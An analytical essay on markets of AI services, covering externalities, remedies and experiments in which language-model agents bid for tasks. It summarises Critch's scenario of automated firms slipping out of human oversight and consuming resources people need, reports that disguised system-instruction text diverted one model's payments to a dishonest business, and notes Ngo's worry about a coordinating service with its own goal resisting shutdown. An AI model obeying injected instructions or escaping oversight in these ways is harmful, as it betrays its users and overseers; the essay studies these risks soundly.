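The problem isn't convex, because an intermediate amount of junk is worse than either extreme. Sending no junk is best, and a charge of 2 per unit would keep the neighbour at zero. But if the neighbour is already sending ten units, the tester has closed and one unit more or less doesn't change the harm. The charge for marginal harm is then zero, so the neighbour keeps sending junk. Finding out which situation is better requires comparing their totals. A regulator who counted current complaints would miss the problem, because a tester that has closed no longer complains.

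A market in permissions to send junk doesn't help if the number of permissions is unlimited, because no price makes supply equal demand. At any price above zero, the tester would do best to shut down and sell as many permissions as it could, but the neighbour never wants more than ten. At a price of zero, the tester would sell none, but the neighbour would want ten.

Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, argued that this kind of failure is inherent in externalities. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, accept that the markets he described fail, but blame the design of those markets and propose a model with explicit property rights. *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities* reconciles the two positions by linking the problem to harmful things firms produce, such as pollution. *Externality,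 Convexity and Institutions* denies that harm is specially connected to nonconvexity, and treats an externality as only a missing market or property right.

The example gives some support to the property-rights view. If the tester has ten permissions to sell, it will sell all of them at any price above 1 and none below. A neighbour that gains 0.8 per unit won't buy, and one that gains 1.2 will buy all ten, which is the best outcome in each case. But somebody first had to set the number of permissions at ten and assign them to the tester.

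### Side effects of combining AI services

A service can pass a defect to the next one without paying for the repair. Suppose one plan in ten has a fault that costs a coding service 20 to fix, and the planner could catch it by spending 1 on every plan. The check would save the coding service 2 per plan on average, but a planner that earns its fee on delivery has no reason to run it. Sacra's *Failure Containment in Agent Workflows* quotes an operations lead at Scale AI, a data company, who describes an agent inventing information and passing it to the next agent, though this is only one person's account.

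Charging for each defect would require defining what counts as one. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarizes a study that sorted the failures in 1,600 records of multi-agent systems at work into 14 types. If the charge covered only some types, a planner could avoid those and still cause the rest.

Services also compete for human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten requests an hour on average, and requests arrive at random at a rate of eight an hour. In the standard queueing model, each request spends an average of half an hour waiting and under review, and one extra request delays the others by a total of about two hours. At nine requests an hour, each takes an hour on average, and an extra one delays the others by a total of about nine hours. A service that considers only its own wait therefore asks for far too many reviews. If the reviewer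 skims to keep up, the queue stays short but more faults get through.

Operators who rely on the same model also create a risk that falls mostly on others. If three checkers each miss 10 percent of faults independently, one fault in a thousand gets past all three, but if they are copies that miss the same faults, one in ten does. Each operator may have good reason to choose the cheapest reliable model, and nobody pays operators to choose a different one. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, points out that such failures are hard to notice because a shared mistake looks like agreement.

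Other harms fall on people who use none of the services. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions the carbon emissions from running AI agents and the local effects of what agents do for their users. It also warns that a crisis among fast-trading agents could spread to the ordinary economy, as in the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices.

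### Satisfied customers and a production web

Unpriced effects could add up to a disaster that no firm intends. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines companies that adopt AI management software because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with each other. They form a "production web" that can run without any outside company, and gradually replace their human workers, on generous terms.

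Customers are happy because goods are plentiful and cheap. That makes it hard to bring a case against the companies under competition law that judges harm by its effect on consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they used to audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web's factories and can't shut them down. Production then uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

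Critch describes one version in which engineering is automated before management, and another in which the banks automate instead of losing their role. The outcome is the same each time, because competitive pressure replaces slower methods with faster ones no matter who takes each step. Correcting one company or one AI system would therefore not be enough. He recommends both making individual systems care about human survival and reducing the pressure to compete, which he sees as complementary.

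One reviewer of the essay thought it portrayed the economy as too efficient, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation. Another thought the biggest dangers come from AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and that the essay draws attention away from those dangers.

It is also unclear why the owners would accept this outcome if their systems obeyed them. Keeping people alive would take a small share of a very rich economy's output, and a firm that paid for it would fall behind only slowly. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income that owners reinvest. An owner who reinvests 95 percent while everyone else reinvests 99 percent still has about 69 percent of their original share of the economy after total wealth has grown ten-thousandfold. Farmland also has a price, so people would lose it only if they sold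 it, had it taken by force or failed to enforce their rights to it.

These objections make extinction through trade alone look unlikely, but they don't remove the externality. Each board may supervise its AI less because its rivals have done so, even though it wishes they would all slow down. The danger is greatest for things that have no owner, such as clean air, and for people with little to sell. The harm can occur whether or not such a web behaves like a single agent.

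### Who measures the harm and who sets the limit?

The main alternatives to a corrective charge are caps, tradable allowances, liability and public rules.

| Remedy | Who measures the harm | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Whoever meters the activity | The authority that issues the cap |
| Tradable allowances | The same meter, with a register of trades | The authority sets the total, and trade settles each service's part |
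| Liability | A court or arbitrator, afterwards | Each service, by weighing precautions against likely damages |
| Public rules | A regulator or its automated monitors | Legislators or the regulator |

A cap suits a harm that rises steeply beyond some level, for the reason Weitzman gave. Suppose two services may each send a reviewer four requests a day. The marginal value of a review is 10 − x to the first service and 6 − x to the second, where x is the number of reviews that service has already received that day. With four reviews each, the total value is 48. If the services can trade, the first buys two allowances at about 4 each, and the total rises to 52 while the reviewer still receives eight requests. But if the first service's requests take two hours each and the second's take one, the trade raises the reviewer's work from 12 hours to 14. To cap the reviewer's work, the allowances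 would have to be in hours, which somebody would have to measure.

Tomašev and colleagues come closest to proposing allowances when they suggest that agents might exchange a special currency for a compute budget or a "real-world action budget". An action budget would limit how much agents do outside their own market, but counting actions is a poor way to measure harm because sending a reminder and emptying a bank account each count as one action.

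Liability doesn't require anyone to set a limit in advance, but it works badly when a service can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a service has assets of 1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of a million. The expected harm is 1,000, but the service's own expected loss is only 1, so it won't pay 100 for a precaution that would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers can estimate the risk. Full compensation also gives victims less reason to take cheap precautions, as it did for Coase's farmer.

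Fault is also hard to trace, because it could lie in the underlying model, the software around it, the user's request, an attack by another agent, or the way several agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. Victims would then not have to identify the member at fault. The members would still have to divide the damages among themselves, and they would have good reason to appoint somebody to watch all of them. Joint liability could therefore lead a group of separate services to create its own integrator.

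The proposed public oversight has several tiers. AI monitors would enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity, and automated systems could freeze an agent or hold a transaction while gathering evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest or most serious cases, using records that nobody can alter. Freezing an agent can stop a fast-moving harm before anyone has put a value on it, but a mistaken freeze halts every service that depends on that agent.

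Human attention would still be scarce. If agents make a million transactions a day and one in a thousand takes an hour of an expert's time, the system needs 125 experts working eight-hour days. Raising the threshold for referring transactions to experts reduces that number but leaves more decisions to AI monitors, which may miss the same problems as the agents they watch. Officials would have to choose the threshold without good evidence, since these proposals are untested. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials on limited tasks, such as running a campus energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

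They also suggest that governments could direct agent markets towards public missions, such as tackling climate change. They acknowledge criticisms, including that officials may favour particular industries and that progress on one mission may harm another. A mission can give agents a reason to reduce a harm that has no market price, but somebody still has to choose the harm and decide how to measure progress.

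A public limit also has to apply wherever the services can operate. In one version of Critch's story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. Software can move more easily than a factory, so a regulator may need to control something less mobile, such as access to local customers or data centres.

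## How well have markets of language-model agents worked?

Researchers have built several experimental markets in which language models compete for work. Most sell the right to take the next step in a job. The client pays only for the finished job, so the designers need a way to pass some of the payment back to the agents whose earlier work made it possible.

### Paying the previous worker

In 1985 the computer scientist John Holland proposed a solution called the bucket brigade. Its agents are simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Every rule that fits the current situation bids for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted before it, and the last rule to act keeps the final reward.

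Suppose a planning service, a coding service and a testing service work on a program in that order, and the client pays 100 for the result. Each service starts with savings of 100 and always bids a tenth of what it has. The planning service acts first, so its payment goes to the house. For simplicity, the work itself costs nothing.

| Run | Bids (planning, coding, testing) | Profits (planning, coding, testing) |
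|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 90 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 19 | 0, 9, 81 |
| 3 | 10, 10.9, 27.1 | 0.9, 16.2, 72.9 |

Only the testing service profits from the first run. It then has more money and bids more, so the coding service profits from the second run and the planning service from the third. Credit for the sale moves back one step per run, so it reaches the planning service even though that service never deals with the client. A rival planning service whose plans nobody could use would pay for its turns, earn nothing and eventually run out of money.

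In the 1990s Eric Baum developed the idea further in a program called the Hayek machine, which removed agents that went broke and introduced new ones. Baum recognized that an agent's ideal bid is the total reward the group can expect if that agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. If every agent bids its ideal amount, the highest bidder is always the right one to act. Baum's work left open whether agents seeking their own profit would bid this way. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, found conditions under which such bidding is an equilibrium.

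### Why the proof needs identical competitors

Chang and colleagues sell each turn to act in a second-price auction. A turn is worth any immediate reward plus the price at which the winner can resell the result. An agent that knows this value does best by bidding it. But the resale price depends on what the next agents bid, so honest bidding is only an equilibrium and may not be best if the other agents bid badly.

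The second-price rule can also leave the platform with a shortfall. Suppose a plan is worth 50 to one coding service and 30 to its only rival. The first service can bid 500 and still pay only 30. If the planning service receives the top bid of 500, the platform has to supply the other 470. Planning services will then compete for money that no client is paying, which is a kind of market bubble.

Chang and colleagues address this by entering at least two copies of every agent. The two highest honest bids are then equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives. Copies also make it harder for a weak agent to hold on to a job by overbidding. Without them, an agent that values a turn at 1 could bid 100 while a better agent, which values it at 2, bids nothing. The better agent can't gain by outbidding the weak one, because it would have to pay 100.

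The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will learn to reach it. Chang and colleagues used small simulations to test whether they would. In one, the agents' only possible actions were steps left or right along a row of positions with a reward at the far end. Groups without copies failed to learn the direct route. The group that learned fastest had copies and passed the second-highest bid back to the seller. In another, agents chose two image transformations in a row to straighten displaced handwritten digits, and a separate program then read the digits correctly about 93 percent of the time.

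These agents were small neural networks that controlled fixed actions. Language models can do far more in one turn, but the value of a turn is much harder to work out.

### A population shaped by bankruptcy

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied the bucket brigade to language models. In each test, all the agents use the same unmodified model and differ only in their written instructions, bids and savings. Each agent's instructions include a condition for acting, and those whose condition is met enter the auction. Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes any that go bankrupt. It then adds varied copies of the richest agents and amended versions of failed ones.

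The system sets a new agent's bid slightly above the highest rival bid the first time the agent qualifies to act, and never changes it. This guarantees the agent at least one turn. If its work is worth less than its bid, it loses money and eventually disappears. If its work is worth more, it accumulates money and the system copies it, with each copy bidding slightly more than the original. Bids therefore rise towards the value of the work without any agent calculating that value. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose the bids, and making bids proportional to wealth as in the bucket brigade example. Fixed bids worked best, which fits Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids could produce speculative bubbles.

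The most prominent result is on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues started with planning, solving and checking agents, each limited to writing a short passage. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, training raised the group's score from 15.9 to 57.0 percent. In the model's published results, one agent that could write a whole solution scored 51.9 percent.

But the paper's comparison of different settings shows that 57.0 percent is the group's best result. The mean was 43.9 percent, well below the single agent's score. For the paper's science test, the means cover checkpoints, measurements taken during training. If the same is true of the mathematics test, weak early populations lowered the mean, and 43.9 percent understates what the trained group could do. Even so, comparing the group's best result with a single published score favours the group.

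The financial research test provides better evidence about what the auction contributed. It used 30 tasks for training and 20 for testing. Each agent had only one of the four research tools, while a single comparison agent had all four. Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
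| No copying of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No new agents based on failed ones | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One agent with every tool | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the mean by 4.5 points, slightly less than one test task is worth. Removing either way of producing new agents lowered it by 19 points or more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from repeatedly rewriting instructions, a form of training the single agent did not receive. The payments may still help indirectly, because an agent's wealth determines whether the system copies or replaces it.

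A comparison with other systems that improve through practice is fairer. On the finance test, the trained group finished at 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a self-improving system whose agents had every tool, a difference of two tasks. On the science test, the group's mean was 8.5 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the self-improving system. The group also wrote programs to move data cheaply between cloud computing centres. Their average cost was 673 over three attempts, while a system that evolved programs without a market reached 930. Both used GPT-5-mini, and the market ran for 30 episodes while the other system ran for 300 iterations. This is probably the strongest result in the paper, although it doesn't separate the effect of the auctions from that of the specialized agents.

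The trained system also works less like a market than it did during training. In testing, Qi and colleagues freeze the bids and stop all payments, so the auction picks the highest-ranked agent whose condition fits. They chose Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B for the mathematics test because those models were weak, and both are now long out of date. A method that helps weak agents with short outputs may add much less to a model that can already finish the job alone.

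### Agents that learn their own bids

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, gave each agent a way to learn what to bid. They also objected to Chang and colleagues' use of identical copies, because competition between such copies eliminates all profit and leaves owners no reason to enter the market, let alone copy their own products for rivals to use. They instead had similar but not identical agents compete in first-price auctions, with each winner paying the previous one.

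A small neural network bids for each agent, while the language model that does the work stays fixed. The network estimates what a turn is worth and learns what fraction of that value to bid. In the most successful version, it lowers the fraction after a win and raises it after a loss.

Gemp and colleagues tested the market on research questions about 1,000 invented controversies, so that the models could not answer from memory. They divided the evidence among four archives. Two agents with different search strategies competed to search each archive, and a sales agent combined the findings into an answer. The researchers compared the market with single agents that could search all four archives. They also tested the market on HotpotQA, where each question required combining facts from two of ten paragraphs.

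| Arrangement | News: success | News: cost per task | HotpotQA: success | HotpotQA: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Market, small model | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| Market, small model, different learning method | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |
| One agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

On the news task, the market came close to the larger model's success rate at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched the single small agent and cost about eight times as much. The small model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the larger one was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so these results are more relevant to current systems than those from Llama-3.1-8B.

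The third row shows that the market's performance depends heavily on how the agents learn to bid. In this version they learn with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares each profit with the average of past profits. As competition reduces profits, a small gain falls below that average, so the agents learn to bid too little. The agents had the same abilities in both versions of the market, but with PPO the market did worse than one small agent working alone.

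### A stage with only one buyer

Gemp and colleagues also tested what happens when a stage has only one buyer, using a simulated chain of translators. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, but going through Spanish cost $0.02. A completed job earned $1. With one translator for each pair of languages, the only agent able to use a Spanish text could buy it for almost nothing. The agent that had translated it into Spanish then couldn't cover its costs and left the market. This removed a buyer from the stage before, and the failure spread back until the market collapsed.

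A second-price auction with one bidder sets a price of zero, so it needs a subsidy to avoid the same result. If the seller receives the buyer's full bid, the platform has to pay that amount, which was $0.88 for a Spanish text in this test. Adding a second translator with slightly different costs for each language pair restored the market under two of the four learning methods. With four translators per pair, all four methods worked.

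A bounded service with a narrow specialty may have no close rival. Weak competition is more dangerous among such services than in a market for single prompts, because a low price at one stage can bankrupt the services at earlier stages. The platform can still enter its own competitor, but only if it has one that can do the work.

### How much the assessor does

In the news and HotpotQA markets, a central language model called an assessor reads the question and everything the agents have found so far. It rates each agent's usefulness for the next step from 0 to 10, and the agents' networks base their bids on those ratings. On the news task, the assessor is instructed to score the sales agent 0 or 1 until the agents have gathered the facts, and to favour agents that hold the missing evidence.

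The assessor therefore does much of what an orchestrator would do. It uses the whole record of the job so far to rate agents for the next step, and the auction uses those ratings to choose one. The assessor accounts for nearly half the market's cost on the news task and about 94 percent on HotpotQA. A central controller that picked the agent with the highest rating might do almost as well, but the comparison with single agents can't test this, because they had no assessor.

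A third test came closer to comparing a market with an orchestrator. Agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash bid to solve difficult mathematics problems, check the solutions or refine them. Another agent bid to submit the current answer, so work continued only while it was worth more than stopping. The market got 74.8 percent of the problems right, compared with 72.6 percent for an orchestrator that decided whether to refine each answer and 69.2 percent for a single attempt without refinement. The market averaged 0.28 refinements per problem, and the orchestrator averaged 0.24.

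The 2.2-point advantage over the orchestrator is statistically significant, but the agents had learned from training problems how to value further work, while the orchestrator worked only from written instructions. Comparing the auction with a trained orchestrator would show how much of the advantage came from the auction.

Other auction designs also rely on central judgements. IEMAS, the routing system built by Liu and colleagues, uses predictions made by its hub. Gemp and colleagues describe a design in which contractors bid for work and subcontract parts of it, but one model estimates the value of the work for everybody.

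### Do the models know what they can do?

A market can do without a central assessor only if the agents know what they are good at. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) used 93 real software repairs to test whether models know this. They asked six models to estimate their chance of success and how many tokens (the small units of text a model processes) they would use, then compared the estimates with the models' actual success and token use.

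| Model | Expected success | Actual success | Expected tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

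Every model used more tokens than it predicted. When Fradkin and Krishnan scored the success estimates task by task, only the two Claude models did better than a forecast that gave every task the same average success rate.

These errors have a large effect on bids. In a simulated auction, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each model's bid from its own estimates. A model received payment only if it succeeded, and the formula included a $2 penalty for failure. If p is the chance of success and c is the cost of the tokens, the lowest bid b at which the model breaks even satisfies:

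p·b = c + 2·(1 − p)

Before token costs, Gemini's average estimate of its success rate, 92.9 percent, gives a bid of about $0.15, while GPT-5.2's estimate of 63.2 percent gives about $1.16. The buyer's maximum price was a random amount between $0 and $1. Gemini therefore won 84.6 percent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 percent, although the two models succeeded equally often on the repairs. At their true average success rate, both should have bid about $0.48 plus token costs.

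In a follow-up, Fradkin and Krishnan gave the models their own records on other tasks. The models' average estimate of their success rate rose from 72.7 to 80.6 percent, close to the actual rate of 79.0 percent. But average profit in the simulated auction barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task. The records corrected the models' general overconfidence or underconfidence, but to bid well, a model also has to predict which tasks it can do.

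All six models now have successors. Some more recent systems try to correct for poor estimates rather than rely on models improving. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, July 2026) describes an auction that adjusts each model's stated confidence before using it to assign a reasoning step. On five main benchmarks, it matched or outperformed single models, conventional routers and systems that try models in sequence. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) leaves the predictions to the companies that supply the models but designs the auction to tolerate prediction errors. It reports a better balance of cost and performance than central routers.

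Neither system repeats the MarketBench experiment on newer models. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and fixed the predictions and decision rules in advance. But Qian studied how wealth grows and misaligned behaviour spreads in small economies, which doesn't directly test whether newer models can price their own work.

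### The same workers with and without a market

Fradkin and Krishnan also built a working market for the six models and tested it on 50 of the repairs. Each model submitted a price and an estimate of its chance of success. A central operator combined these into a score and gave the repair to the highest-scoring model. If the first attempt failed, a different model could make a second.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
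|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market with records of past performance | 28 |
| Central router with the same six models | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with up to two attempts | 24 |

In the first run, the market did better than GPT-5.2 alone, but it could use six models and try a different one after a failure. The central router, which had the same models and the same limit of two attempts, solved 27 tasks, while the market solved 23 when Fradkin and Krishnan reran it for this comparison. They conclude that the original gain came mainly from having several different models, not from the bidding.

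Even that conclusion is tentative, because the two market runs were meant to be identical but differed by six tasks, a gap as large as most of those in the table. Gemini's overconfidence also seems to have hurt the second run, where its aggressive bids displaced better workers. The market with performance records completed one more task than the router, which is far too small a difference to show that its allocation was better.

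The models' tools mattered more than how tasks were assigned. In the market, a model submitted a repair without running tests or revising it during an attempt. When GPT-5.2 could do both, it solved 37 of the same 50 tasks alone, 13 more than it had solved alone without those tools. With similar tools, always choosing the right model would have solved 42, so perfect allocation could have added at most five tasks to the best single model's total.

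### Second attempts and long tasks

Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes a later experiment in which Krishnan compared a market with a single model and an orchestrator. The experiment used 15 handwritten tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. The orchestrator split each task among three workers, looked for faults in their answers and revised the result. In the market, three models bid for each task, and the system then judged the answer. It could give a failed task to another model, and it updated the models' reputations.

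| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |
| One model | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Orchestrator | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |

The market tied with the lone model overall and cost slightly less. The orchestrator cost about four times as much as the market and scored lower. But the market's advantage on reasoning depended heavily on one probability problem, whose correct answer appeared only in the market runs. Because there were only five reasoning tasks, scoring 10 instead of 0 on that problem would be enough to produce the whole two-point gap.

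Krishnan attributes the market's success on reasoning mainly to second attempts by different models. Suppose two models each solve a certain kind of problem 60 percent of the time and fail independently. If a judge always recognizes a wrong answer, trying the second model when the first fails raises the success rate to 84 percent. The gain is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same problems. A simple instruction to try another model after a failure would give the same gain without any bids.

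The results were different for coding, where the lone model won two of the five tasks and tied on another, while the orchestrator and the market won one each. Krishnan attributes this to most of the tasks needing one consistent design, with the unusual cases and all the parts considered together. The orchestrator won a refactoring (reorganizing existing code) task because its parts were easier to separate. The market also assigned work badly. It gave nine of the 15 coding runs to GPT-5.2 and two to a Claude Opus model, and no model took the other four.

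Fifteen tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the division between coding and reasoning makes sense, because independent attempts help with a problem that has a single checkable answer, while a design whose parts depend on each other benefits from one worker that can keep track of the whole design. It is uncertain whether newer models still show this difference, since a model that can manage a larger design might also be better at dividing it among others.

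### Buyers who take the first offer

Assigning work efficiently also requires buyers to compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (October 2025) found that language models often failed to do this. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, simulated markets for restaurant meals and home contractors. Customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and chose an offer. An offer satisfied a customer only if it included every item and feature the customer needed.

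In a test of whether the order in which offers arrived affected choices, customers' agents chose the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers more than the other models did, picked the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but it gives businesses a reason to spend money on replying faster instead of improving their service.

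More choice also made the results worse. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 agents used minimal reasoning, so their result may not reflect what the model could do with more time. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists led the agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

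The agents did much better when the search returned only the three best matches. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, customers gained almost as much as possible. Some agents could also be manipulated. Text disguised as system instructions could divert all of GPT-4o's payments to a dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick in the test.

These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A platform can also avoid the problem by collecting offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order. The auctions in *Economy of Minds* and in Gemp and colleagues' market compare all eligible bids before choosing a winner, so replying quickly brings no advantage.

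### What the auctions decide

Most of these experiments use a market to choose which agent acts next or which model receives a whole task. They seldom involve several services trading off parts of one design. The mathematics market comes closest, because the submitter bids by weighing the value of another refinement against the cost of continuing.

In principle, a sequential auction could also determine how much effort one stage should put into helping the next. In the earlier example, a plan with thoroughness y cost y² to produce and was worth 6y − y²/2 to a coding service. If two equally good coding services bid for the plan and can judge its value, competition raises its price to about that value. A planning service that chooses y = 1 earns 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. At y = 2 it earns 10 − 4 = 6, and at y = 3 it earns 13.5 − 9 = 4.5. It therefore chooses y = 2, which is also best for the two stages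 together.

With only one coding service, the price could fall to almost nothing, and the planning service would have no reason to check its plan. Gemp and colleagues' market also doesn't test this kind of adjustment directly, because its agents learn how much to bid but can't learn to do more thorough work. The agents in *Economy of Minds* can change their instructions, so they might learn to produce work that later agents value more. But the experiments measure final scores, not whether the agent at each stage put in the right amount of effort.

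Parallel work is harder to fit into these markets. If a testing service and a manual writer both need the same code, the auction still sells it to only one of them. A price based on the testing service's needs could then lead the coding service to neglect details that matter to the manual. Gemp and colleagues' system requires each task to pass through one agent at a time, so their experiments don't cover this case. A direct test would give several services a shared budget and deadline, let each change its own part of the design, and compare coordination by prices with coordination by an orchestrator that had the same models, tools and number of attempts.

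## Does a market of bounded services stay bounded?

Drexler argues for building AI out of limited services partly on safety grounds. But if prices coordinate the services well, limits on each service may not add up to a limit on the whole.

When the conditions for strong duality hold, services that respond to the right prices carry out the plan that solves the joint problem. A single optimizer with the same objective and resources would choose the same plan. Some dangers come from the plan itself, whatever the motives of the services that carry it out, so limits on each service don't by themselves limit what the whole system does.

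Suppose a lender tells its AI services to maximize revenue. One service finds people who are short of money, another writes to them, and a third sets the loan terms. The most profitable plan may be to trap people in debts they can't repay. Each service has a small, finite task, and none plans to trap anyone. But desperate borrowers bring in more revenue, so the other services will pay more for their names, and the first service will look for more of them. A single powerful agent with the same objective would arrive at the same plan.

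### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

Two recent papers prove that safety checks on separate parts of a system can miss dangers in the whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers a forbidden capability that requires two other capabilities at once. For example, if one service can read customers' records and another can send messages outside the company, the two together can leak the records even though neither can do so alone.

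*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are safe on every input when they run alone but unsafe when they run together. In its model, running the whole system for up to Nⁿ steps reveals whether it is safe, where n is the number of agents and N depends on the model's parameters. If N were 1,000, testing one agent would take up to a thousand steps, and testing four together would take up to a trillion.

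These theorems show that unsafe combinations exist, not that they are common. A market may make the profitable ones more likely, because it rewards services for finding partners with complementary abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to test how agents behave together, even if each has passed its own evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents in a controlled environment over many rounds, since these failures often take time to develop.

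### What the market maximizes

In the example with 12 units of compute, the services measured their gains on a common scale, so "the joint problem" had a clear meaning. Separately owned services may have no common scale. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) proved that a competitive equilibrium still maximizes a weighted sum of the participants' utilities. Each participant's weight is inversely proportional to its marginal utility of income (how much its utility would rise with a little more money). The proof assumes that marginal utility does not rise as participants get more goods and that production has no increasing returns.

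Suppose two owners have budgets of 30 and 10 to spend on 12 units of compute, and each gets a utility of ln x from x units. They spend everything, so the price is 40/12, or about 3.33 per unit, and they buy 9 and 3 units. Each owner's marginal utility of income is 1 divided by their budget, and the inverses of these give weights of 30 and 10. The split of 9 and 3 maximizes the weighted sum of utilities, 30·ln x₁ + 10·ln x₂.

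Negishi's proof works by adjusting the weights. With equal weights, each owner would get 6 units, which cost 20. The richer owner would have 10 left over and the poorer one would be 10 short, so the richer owner's weight has to rise. Negishi proved that some set of weights balances every budget.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the theorem concludes that the market gives the most weight to those with the least need. In a market of AI services, whoever hands out the budgets therefore influences what it optimizes for, perhaps without intending to.

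The theorem doesn't make a market the same as an agent with a fixed goal. The weights depend on the equilibrium, so they change when budgets or prices change. An agent might try to protect its goal from such changes, but a market has no similar tendency unless some of its participants have it.

### Drexler's reply

Section 6 of Drexler's 2019 report argues that a system of rational agents need not maximize any utility function. There is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities, and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with an outcome that all of them would want to change. Some services compete for the same job or criticize each other's proposals. Others are fixed functions, like a translation program that always gives the same output for the same text, and can't adapt to serve another agent's purpose. A group of agents also differs in structure from a single agent,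 since a client can consult one member and then its competitor.

This refutes the idea that every group of agents is really one agent, but it is a weaker argument against treating a market that works well as one agent. If services end up with an outcome that all of them would change, they haven't solved the joint problem, and prices are meant to correct that. Fixed functions can also solve the joint problem. Each of the three programs that reached the split of 6, 4 and 2 was a fixed function that returned a quantity for each price.

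The difference in structure matters more. A company can ask one service to criticize a plan that others produced, or replace a service without the others' consent. A single agent that had adopted the plan as its own goal might hide it or resist being shut down. Duality implies only that the two systems would choose the same plan, not that they are equally easy to inspect and stop.

Drexler doesn't regard the question as settled. In section 14.8, he warns that connected services could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and says there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. He calls for research on how to design stable, transparent systems and on what makes a system behave like an agent. He sees agents that people build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, as an especially difficult problem.

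Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that the danger would come from the service that combines the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out very long-term plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo also expected companies to remove people who slow the system down, until the system ran itself with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

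Prices address only part of Ngo's concern. A coordinator that adjusts one price according to total demand needs no understanding of the world and can't make long-term plans. But a company can still build shareholder value into the gains that its services report, and the coordinator will then help the services maximize it.

### Gaps in real markets

Another reply is that real markets fall well short of the theory. Hammond (1997), in a chapter on general equilibrium, notes that economists usually admit that competition may face barriers, markets may be incomplete and information may be lacking. Indivisible jobs and unpriced harms are further problems. The services may therefore never reach the plan a single optimizer would choose.

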